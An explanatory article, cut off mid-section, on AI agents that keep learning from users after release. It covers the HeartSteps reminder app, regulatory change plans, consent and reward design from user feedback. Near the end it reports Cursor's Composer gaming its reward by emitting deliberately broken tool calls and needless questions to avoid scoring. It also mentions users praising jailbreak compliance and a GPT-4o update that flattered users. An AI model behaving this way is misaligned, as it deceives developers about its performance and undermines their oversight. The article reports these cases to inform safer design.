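# Keeping AI agents safe while they learn from the people they serve

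## What it means for an agent to learn among people

Live learning means changing an AI agent's behaviour after release through its interactions with real people. An agent here is a system that chooses one action after another and receives information about the result of each, such as a coding assistant, a household robot or a phone app that decides when to send a reminder. Most agents do not learn after release, because their developers train, test and then freeze them, and any improvement has to wait for the next version. When an agent does keep learning, the interactions it learns from also affect the people involved, so its safety depends on those effects as well as on what the agent learns.

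### One cycle of a reminder app

HeartSteps is a phone app that prompts people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald et al., 2019) describes the learning algorithm of the app's second version, built for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was mildly raised. Five times a day, the app decides whether to send a walking suggestion.

The app first observes the user's location, the temperature, recent step counts and how often the user has been opening the app. It also keeps a running total of recent prompts, which the designers call the dosage. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old total by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last decision. The dosage approaches 20 if the user gets a prompt every time, and it halves in a little under three days if all prompts stop.

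Then it acts. The rule that turns a situation into a choice of action is the agent's policy. In HeartSteps the policy gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no:

probability of sending = Pr( f(s)·β > η(x) ), held between 0.1 and 0.8

Here f(s)·β is the extra walking that a prompt would produce in situation s, and η(x) is the estimated reduction in later walking from one more prompt at dosage x. The weights β are uncertain, so the app uses a distribution of plausible values to calculate the probability that sending a prompt is the better choice. When the app has little data about a user, that distribution is wide and the decision is close to a coin toss.

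Half an hour later, the app receives the user's reaction as a step count from a wristband. The logarithm of that count is the reward, the number that training tries to make as large as possible. Overnight, the app re-estimates β and η from everything this user has done so far. The next day, it is more likely to send prompts in situations where they seemed to produce extra walking. Training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely is called reinforcement learning, or RL. The app's first estimates come from an earlier study of 37 sedentary adults. In the full trial, 91 users also received prompts at fixed probabilities for a week before the learning algorithm took over, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023).

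Much of the learning depends on the limits of 0.1 and 0.8. The app still sends a prompt one time in ten when the data make prompts at that hour appear useless, and withholds it one time in five when they appear to work. Trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them is called exploration. If the app stopped prompting in the evenings altogether, it would never find out that the user's evenings had become free.

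### Trying and asking

HeartSteps is an example of active learning, in which the agent chooses what to try or ask instead of receiving a fixed dataset. HeartSteps only tries things, but it could also ask users questions on the screen, such as "Was this a good moment?"

In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans gives a simple model of the version in which the agent asks. At each step, the agent decides whether to ask a person what the reward is. It tries to maximise the sum of R − c·q, where R is the reward, q is 1 if it asked and 0 if it did not, and c is the burden on the person who has to answer. The reward counts whether or not the agent sees it, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer will improve enough later decisions to outweigh c.

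An agent can try an action to see what a person does, but the person then bears the action's effects. Asking a question takes up the person's attention and reveals only what they say, but the agent can ask before it acts, which matters a good deal when the action in doubt is dangerous. Many systems ask questions without learning actively in this sense. ADAPT, a nine-month trial planned for autumn 2026 that also uses the HeartSteps app, will send its participants weekly questionnaires. The agent will learn from the answers but won't choose the questions. A separate randomisation decides who gets the long form and who gets the short one (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*).

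### Two safety questions

Anyone who runs such an app has to know both whether people come to harm while it learns and whether what it learns is harmful, because either can happen without the other.

The HeartSteps app sends nothing when sensors suggest that the user is driving. Without that rule, it would probably still have learned a decent policy. People who are driving seldom take a walk in the next half hour, so prompts to drivers would have earned little reward and become as rare as the floor of 0.1 allows. But the app would have learned this by sending prompts to people in traffic. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a learner that works purely by trial and error will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and met the bad result. In HeartSteps, even the data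 from a crash would not have identified it as a catastrophe, because the reward is a step count and the crash would have been recorded as a half hour with few steps.

Now suppose the driving rule is back, so that no single prompt can do much damage, and the app maximises only steps in the next 30 minutes. Liao and colleagues expected trouble from this set-up. A prompt tends to help at once and hurt later, as people get used to the messages or tired of them, so an agent that optimises only for the next half hour may send too many. Nobody is harmed during learning, but the finished policy prompts its most responsive users so often that they stop responding. Because the app maximises only steps, it would also count a user with a bad knee who obeys every prompt as a success.

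The designers included the term η to prevent this, but the pilot data show that it worked only partly. One of the first eight participants did not respond to prompts at all. The estimated benefit of prompting this person fell below zero, yet the probability of sending a prompt stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which meant one to two useless prompts a day. Another participant responded strongly at first and began to tire around 10 July, but the app's probabilities did not start to fall until 16 July. These harms were mild and the group was very small, but they occurred even though the designers had foreseen the problem. The designers reported the harms themselves and began revising the algorithm.

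One remedy cannot replace another either. A ban on prompting drivers does not change the reward, and a better reward does not stop the agent from trying a bad action the first time. Sometimes the remedies conflict. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on a related conflict. Treating today's participants as well as possible requires using what the agent already knows, while finding the best policy for later users requires more experiments on today's participants. HeartSteps made this tradeoff knowingly. Its limits of 0.1 and 0.8 probably reduced the benefit to its participants and made the data more useful for the next version.

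Research on the two questions began separately. In TAMER, a method from the late 2000s, a person watched an agent act and supplied the reward by hand, so the agent had to learn human judgement. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel took up the other question, safe exploration, in 2012 with agents that explore only where they can get back, and in 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed it among five research problems. A year later, Saunders and colleagues had a human overseer block an agent's catastrophic moves in Atari games. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) treated safe exploration and the alignment of a robot with human values as two stages of one programme. Language models have since brought both questions to a far larger public. For example, Cursor's developers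 retrain its coding agent on users' reactions to its suggestions, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

### Why people are harder than a simulator

The best-known successes of RL came in games, where an agent can fail any number of times. An Atari agent may play for 100 million time steps, and Saunders and colleagues note that researchers do not care if it dies millions of times during training. The ADAPT agent will make at most 432 decisions about each person, twelve a week for 36 weeks. It cannot restart a participant after a bad month, and if a user deletes the app, it loses whatever it might have learned from the mistake.

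The reactions themselves give the agent little information. *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021) describes PAUL, a Dutch exercise app tested on a handful of users. Every hour, the agent decides whether to send a reminder, and it earns a reward of 1 if the user exercises before the next decision. The app records exercise only after the user presses a start button, so if someone responds to a reminder by going for a walk without their phone, the agent receives the same signal as if they had ignored it.

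Delay makes this worse. ADAPT's reward is a weekly score for how people feel about being active, chosen because those feelings may affect whether they keep it up. The agent makes twelve decisions a week but receives at most one score, since some participants will not fill it in, and it has to work out which prompts helped. Irritation takes even longer to affect the score. In the causal diagram that Liu and colleagues drew up with experts, too many prompts this week make the app seem less useful next week, and the score falls the week after that.

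People also differ in how much a mistake harms them. The eight HeartSteps pilot users walked on average 125 more steps in the half hour after a decision time than they had in their first week, before the app sent any prompts. One person gained 243 steps and another lost 38, though with no comparison group, some of the change may have nothing to do with the app. Trials can exclude the most vulnerable people, as Wang and colleagues did when they left out anyone with a medical condition that ruled out exercise. A released app seldom screens its users this way, and its early estimates come from whoever took part in the trial.

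Some users are hostile. Hardly anyone gains by deceiving an app that adapts only to them, but designers have good reason to pool data across users because it speeds up learning, and then one person's false signals affect everyone else. Gu and colleagues list adversaries who deliberately mislead a robot's training as an open problem. Even honest people's signals change. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that human feedback depends on what the robot is currently doing, so a trainer may praise a clumsy grasp in the first week and criticize it in the tenth.

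People also change, partly because of the agent. In the first HeartSteps study, suggestions had less effect on walking the longer a participant had been in the study. The designers used its records to build simulated users and test the new algorithm before release, and it beat a standard learner for 29 of the 37 simulated users. But the simulation replayed each person's recorded locations and activity whatever the app did. Simulated users could tire of prompts only by responding less as the dosage rose, and they could not uninstall the app. The test was sensible, but the team still had to learn from real people how soon they tire of being prompted.

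### Why the agent cannot ignore its surroundings

Given all this, freezing the policy before release looks attractive. The first HeartSteps study did more or less that: it sent prompts with a constant probability of 0.30, which comes to one and a half a day for a user who is always available, whether they help or not. An agent that does not respond to its surroundings repeats its errors for as long as it runs, and to the same people. (The learning version did hardly better by its one unresponsive participant. Being able to learn is no guarantee of learning fast enough.)

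Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue against freezing an agent's policy at release. Conditions later change because of the agent's own actions, outside events, shifts in the goals of the people in charge, and situations that training never contained, so a fixed policy gets worse until someone retrains it. *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* estimates what adaptation could add by simulating text messages to patients who miss their medication. In the simulation, a learning system raised adherence by 5 to 14 percentage points over existing approaches by identifying each patient's obstacle, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects, and tracking how it changed. But the simulation assumed that a message helps only when it matches the patient's obstacle, which built in an advantage for the system that matches best.

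The obvious objection to letting an agent keep learning is that only a fixed policy can be tested exhaustively. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They are right, but this shows only that freezing a policy is risky, not that unattended learning is less so. They also say their argument applies only where the agent receives a reward signal that can be trusted, and their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept. HeartSteps had a signal of that kind, a noisy but real step count that arrived half an hour after each of the day's five decisions. An app that followed only this signal would probably have sent too many prompts.

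In practice, there is usually a middle course between freezing an agent and letting it learn without limits. HeartSteps adjusts its estimates every night, within limits that its designers set in advance. Gazi and colleagues describe how, between deployments, the research team has dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the reward. Each change first required human oversight and new analysis of the data.

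## Deciding what may change after release, and how fast

Every night HeartSteps re-estimates a small set of numbers for each user, and its designers set everything else. Other agents learn on a much larger scale, with one model serving every customer. Before the first update, the operator of such a system must decide whether it learns from users at all, which part of it changes, how many people each change reaches, and whether anyone reviews a change before it goes live.

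### What an update can change

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents improve with experience at office work, describes an update with a short formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The state s is whatever the agent keeps outside the model, such as notes and saved procedures. The agent's recent experience is e, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. A developer can let U change the weights, the stored state or both.

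Changing the weights can alter the agent's behaviour on any task, including tasks unrelated to the feedback. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. One compromise is to keep the main model fixed and train a small set of extra weights that the developer can detach later. The most cautious option is to keep all weights fixed and change only stored text.

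In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can improve by using stored text. Their agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule that it could look up next time. Without these notes, the open-weights model Mistral Large never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With them, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the original when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was also shown the correct actions after a failure. These gains are partly due to the design, since the agent repeated the same tasks and, when shown the correct actions, had already seen the answers. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem also work for the company that makes the memory system.

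Unfamiliar work is a harder test. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on 120 tasks, with the models' weights frozen. Each task had five levels, and an agent had to pass each level to reach the next. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels, even with a diagnosis and a second try after each failure. The score depends on both how hard the tasks were and how well the agent learned from them, so it does not show that changing the weights would have worked better.

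The table below compares the options. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

| Choice | Speed of improvement | Reach of an error | Ease of reversal | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live learning, retrain offline | Slow, often months | Old errors stay with every user until the next version | Easy: reinstall the previous version | Best, if training uses no user records |
| Change the main model's weights | Broad gains, but each update takes work | Any task, even unrelated ones | Easy to restore a checkpoint, hard to remove one lesson | Worst: the model may memorise records |
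| Train a small add-on | Moderate | Wherever the add-on is active | Easy: detach it | May memorise records, but the developer can delete it |
| Change stored text only | Fast, sometimes by the next conversation | Wherever the agent looks up the text | Easy, if someone can find the bad entry | People can inspect the records, and can also leak them |
| Update one user's version | Slow, because one person supplies little data | One person | Easy | Data can stay with that person |
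| Update everyone's version | Fast, because users' data add up | Everyone | Easy for the software, not for harm already done | One person's data affects what others see |
| Reviewed batches | Days to months | A reviewer can stop it before release | Easy: few versions, all dated | Time to remove sensitive records |
| Continuous updates | Minutes to hours | Users may meet it before any reviewer does | Harder: many updates could be the cause | Little time to remove anything |

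A system combines several rows of the table. HeartSteps changes a few numbers for one person at a time, so it can update every night without review and do only limited damage. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, changes the shared weights of a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new version and collect users' reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

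### Continual learning or a frozen model

Behdin and colleagues regard Cursor Tab as a model for others. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, in which an agent still receives a trustworthy reward after release but cannot reach the best possible policy, because the world is too complex or its resources are too limited. A checkers program that has solved the game falls outside this category, since more learning cannot improve its results. In measurable deployment, no policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation it will meet, so the best agent never stops adjusting. If the agent is only retrained periodically, its performance declines after each retraining until the next one restores it.

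They demonstrate the decline with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. An agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction grows over 250,000 time steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's policy and ran it without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, the copies fell behind because they had never learned to push hard enough against the increased friction. The experiment isolates how much performance is lost when learning stops, but the agent receives an exact reward at every step and its failures don't hurt anyone.

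The position paper's best commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that learns from each match. Each assignment moves a driver, which changes the options for the next match. Lyft credits the system with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year. But before the global rollout, the company ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live use and compare the results. Lyft's engineers also said it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Lyft's success supports live learning after careful review, a weaker claim than the position paper's.

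Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This is evidence that training on users' reactions can work, but not that it has to happen every two hours, because a weekly update might have achieved most of the same gain.

The main argument for freezing a model is that its test results continue to apply, and this argument is stronger when updates are fast. If a safety test takes two days and the model changes every two hours, the results apply to a version that is 24 updates old. Reviewers of a frozen model also have time to look for harms that the reward leaves out, such as the walker's bad knee. Tablan and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in avoiding weight updates, add that each update requires training infrastructure and new evaluations and safety checks.

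The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning. They object to people deciding when and how it happens, because this limits the agent to what people already know. Their examples of fields where this limit matters most are extraterrestrial exploration and stock trading. By contrast, the safety of an agent that sends health reminders or edits a customer's code depends in large part on a person who can refuse an update.

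A rough calculation can compare the costs of waiting and of haste. Let T be the number of days between updates and d the extra failures per 100 requests that each day of ageing adds. A fraction p of updates are bad. A bad update reaches a fraction f of users and causes h extra failures per 100 of their requests for τ days, until someone reverses it. Then:

average loss = d·T/2 + p·f·h·τ/T

The first term is the loss from an ageing model and the second is the loss from bad updates. The total is smallest when T = √(2·p·f·h·τ/d). Suppose d is 0.1, 2% of updates are bad, and a bad one reaches everyone and causes 20 extra failures per 100 requests for two days. The best interval is then four days, with an average loss of 0.4 failures per 100 requests. The average loss would be about 1.5 with monthly updates and about 9.6 with updates every two hours.

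If the developer gives each update to 5% of users first and catches bad updates there, the best interval between updates drops to about 21 hours. If each update still goes to everyone at once, but a failure caused by a bad update does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the best interval rises to 40 days.

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that p stays the same however often the developer updates. Small updates are probably less likely to be bad, which is a good argument for updating often. But if the reward is wrong, every update pushes the agent in the same bad direction, and small steps only make the change harder to notice.

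Behdin and colleagues suggest that practitioners ask whether their system receives a continuing reward, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is too slow, costly or otherwise insufficient. Practitioners whose agents serve people must also ask whether anyone would notice a bad update before it did lasting harm. If not, they should keep the shared model frozen between reviewed updates. They can make changes that affect only one user faster, as long as those changes stay within tested limits.

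### How regulators approve a system that keeps changing

US law normally requires a medical device manufacturer to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device that made such a change every night would need a new submission each time. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

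The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in one. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three components:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It gives their expected frequency and states whether software or people will carry them out, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients.
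- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to give fewer false alarms and release it without a new submission, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the new claim needs a new submission.

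Comparing each update with the *original* device keeps small losses from adding up. Suppose the margin is one percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could each lose a point and pass, and the monitor would then miss ten more emergencies in every hundred.

A manufacturer also has to follow the plan's methods. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a change listed in the plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the protocol's, so it needs a new submission. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes by itself, but it calls these more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates.

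The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Substantially modifying such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under myctrl.tools' copy of *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that a system whose intended purpose changes counts as a new system.

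The Act also requires developers to eliminate feedback loops in which a learning system's biased outputs could influence its later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible (European Commission, *Article 15*). The minimum sending probability of 0.1 in HeartSteps is one way to break such a loop, because the app keeps collecting evidence even about users who seem to ignore it. The Act also relies on monitoring after sale, which a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as key to dealing with the risks of systems that go on learning.

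Providers have more time to prepare than they expected. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, also revises the definition of a safety component, because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

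Both regimes depend on the manufacturer's foresight, because a plan that limits how much measured quantities can change doesn't protect against harms that nobody thought to measure.

### Consent to training

A provider with an approved change plan still needs a legal basis, such as consent, to train on conversations that contain personal data, because the AI Act leaves the EU's general data protection law in force, as Osborne Clarke's text shows.

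Companies often ask for consent through an account setting. In August 2025, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced that Anthropic would ask people with personal Claude accounts, but not business customers, whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, and the chats of those who refused for 30 days. The switch was already on when the notice appeared, so people who clicked "Accept" without reading had agreed. This is weak consent, and it is even weaker when the system will change its behaviour because of what those people say.

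A setting of this kind also covers only the use of recorded data, but an agent that learns live also explores by trying actions to see how people respond. Someone who lets a company train on their old chats has not obviously agreed to receive prompts that the app expects to be useless, so a developer should ask for consent to training and exploration separately.

How much a user can take back depends on where the agent stores what it learned from them. A developer can delete a stored note or a model kept for that user alone, which removes most of what the agent learned from them. If the user's data helped train shared weights, the developer can leave it out of the next training run, but the current model keeps whatever it learned.

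When a model learns from its users' work, the data can include people who never use the product. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains customers' models on feedback from work, and that Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say people stay in control of the training, but a contract can contain confidential facts about several companies, and the lawyer who corrects the model's summary cannot consent for all of them.

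Consent can also go out of date as the system changes. The FDA recommends that a device's label tell users that it has an authorised change plan and that updates may alter its performance or use. With each update, the label should describe what changed and how users will hear about it, for example through a version history. A reminder app could tell users what changed in a short message after each shared update.

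### A change plan for the reminder app

The plan below applies these ideas to an app like HeartSteps. The sending limits of 0.1 and 0.8 and the driving rule come from HeartSteps itself, and the other limits are suggestions. The clinician is a doctor or nurse who does not work on the algorithm.

| Part of the app | What may change | Limits | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's estimates of benefit and fatigue | Every night, automatically | Uses only that user's data | Nobody, within the limits |
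| Probability of sending a prompt | At each decision, automatically | 0.1 to 0.8; may rise by at most 0.1 a night in any given situation but fall by any amount; 0.1 after 14 days of estimated benefit below zero; 0 whenever the user asks | Nobody, within the limits; research lead and clinician, to change them |
| Starting estimates for new users | Every three months, in one batch | Data only from users who agreed to share it; step counts and deletions of the app within a set margin of the *first* release | Research lead and clinician |
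| Wording of suggestions | Once a month, in one batch | No medical advice, no attempts to cause guilt | Clinician |
| Reward | Never automatically | New simulation and a small trial first | Clinician and ethics board |
| Driving rule and off switch | Never through learning | The team may only make them stricter | Research lead |
| Purpose of the app | Outside the plan | Adding medication reminders, for example, needs a new plan | Ethics board, and a regulator where the law requires it |

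The limit on nightly change applies only to increases, because unwanted prompts annoy people, while too few prompts mostly means they miss a few walks. The 14-day rule is for users like the pilot participant who never responded and still got one or two prompts a day. With five decisions a day, a probability of 0.1 would cut that to about one prompt every two days, still enough for the app to notice if the person's habits change. Returning to an earlier version should need no approval, so that whoever is on duty can do it at once.

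Suppose the team retrains the starting estimates and finds that the new model times its prompts better. If it also passes the comparison with the first release, the research lead and the clinician can approve it. Now suppose the model also predicts which users are about to delete the app, and someone proposes messaging them to change their minds. Even if the prediction is accurate, the team would have to write a new plan, because keeping people on the app is a different purpose from getting them to walk.

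## Turning people's reactions into a training signal

The change plan for the reminder app forbids automatic changes to the reward because every other update depends on it. HeartSteps can count steps, but a coding assistant or chatbot has no comparable measure. Its developers have to infer whether an answer was good from what users do and say, then turn that into a number.

### Ratings, kept work, follow-ups and corrections

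Users give explicit feedback when they rate an answer, for example with a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a rating, such as keeping an edit. The table compares four common signals.

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses | When it arrives | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How the user felt about an answer | Errors the user did not notice | Within seconds or minutes | The few users who bother to rate |
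| Accepted or kept work | Whether the user found it worth using | Faults that appear later | Seconds for a suggestion, an hour or more for an edit that stays | Nearly everyone, mostly without thinking of it as feedback |
| Follow-up message | Whether the user had to ask again | Users who gave up and left | With the next message | Users who continue the conversation |
| Correction | What was wrong and what the user wanted instead | Errors the user cannot spot, and corrections that are wrong | With the next message, or when the user edits the work | Users who know enough to explain |

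Users rarely rate a chatbot's messages. On Meta's AI chatbot, they put a heart, or "Love" reaction, on about one message in a thousand, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, so they are of little use for judging how well the chatbot handles a spreadsheet.

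Accepted work is plentiful, but developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a code editor records a rejection whenever the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. It therefore also records one when a programmer spends more than ten seconds carefully reading a long suggestion.

The simplest way to score a follow-up message is to look for keywords. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) subtract 1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and add up to 1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They shrink the score when the user has changed the subject. Their system uses the score to learn which of a user's stored preferences to look up, but a word like "redo" does not identify what went wrong. The system may have looked up the wrong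 preference, or the model may have ignored the right one. Hao and colleagues guess which happened by checking whether the system had found a relevant preference before the complaint. They apply 90% of the update to the lookup if it had not, and 20% if it had. When they removed this step, the learned values grew out of control.

### How noisy follow-up messages are

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people mostly compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people used GPT models for free and shared their logs. A message could contain praise or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information.

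In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, and praise was rare. Satisfied users presumably tend to leave sooner, so a system that learns from long conversations gets feedback mostly from people with a problem.

Detecting the feedback automatically was much harder. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models can probably do better, but only up to a point, because even the human annotators sometimes disagreed.

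Even if praise were detected perfectly, a system that reinforced whatever users praised would learn to comply with improper requests. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and researchers who read the examples found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to go further.

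Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the feedback. Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones gave mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers to address each complaint, and trained on the rewrites. The same model did better on short questions with this training than with training on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to random requests (6.7 against 6.4 out of 10), but worse on the difficult requests (24.5 against 28.9). They suggest one reason may be that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

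### Cursor Tab and the option of showing nothing

Cursor Tab gets a cleaner signal, because users accept or ignore each suggestion within seconds. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides suggestions that fall below a threshold. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor built the threshold into the reward instead.

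In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then:

expected reward of showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If the chance is 40%, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.15. If it is 10%, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The developer's choice of t sets how many unwanted interruptions a good suggestion is worth, and at 25% one acceptance makes up for three rejections.

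Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, suggesting a closing bracket would get the same reward as suggesting a whole function.

To improve the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method that lets the model choose partly at random and then makes each choice more or less likely according to its reward:

change in weights ∝ average of [ reward × ∇ log π(action | situation) ]

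Here π is the probability the model gave to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The formula is correct only if the average is over actions chosen by the current version of the model. Such data is called on-policy. After one update, all the logged suggestions come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

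Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new model would make 790 for the same amount of work and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Users got about as much help as before with fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. But the percentages are Cursor's own, and they don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

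### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's agent for whole programming tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of Composer's RL takes place in simulations of real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

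One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on test suites, including its own benchmark of programming tasks, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The hurry is again to keep the training data on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's sessions makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping. Suppose the old version wrote too many comments, and users deleted them. One update makes comments rarer. If Cursor reused the same sessions for ten more updates, each would make comments rarer still, even if the current version already wrote too few. Users' reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch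 of them.

Weekly releases could also use on-policy data, but they would allow only one update a week, compared with about 33 at Cursor's fastest pace.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These figures again come from Cursor, which published no sample sizes or margins of error with them. They also measure much the same reactions as the rewards used in training, so we would expect some gain even if the code had not improved.

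### How Composer learned to avoid being scored

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, both of which arose from a rule that left some actions unscored.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes a call is malformed. Cursor originally discarded these examples from training, and Composer began to produce broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose, as a simplification, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though they never earn a reward. Cursor fixed the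 problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose any reward by asking a question instead of editing. It learned to ask questions to put off risky edits. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but this rule never penalised questions, however rarely Composer edited, so its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new rule. In Evans's model of an agent that asks for help, each question reduces the reward by c, which would remove this loophole if c were high enough.

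Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This works well for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a needless question still has the bug. Before training starts, a developer should list every way the agent can avoid being scored, including errors, refusals, questions and timeouts, and decide how much to penalize each.

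Simulated training has similar problems. Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used only its terminal tool. Cursor found these behaviors by monitoring the training and added rewards to correct them.

### Meta's prediction of hearts

Acceptance is a convenient reward for code suggestions because users press Tab to accept them, but chat users have no equivalent action. Users gave hearts to only one message in a thousand, so Meta could not wait for a reaction to each answer its model generated during training. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF), has three steps.

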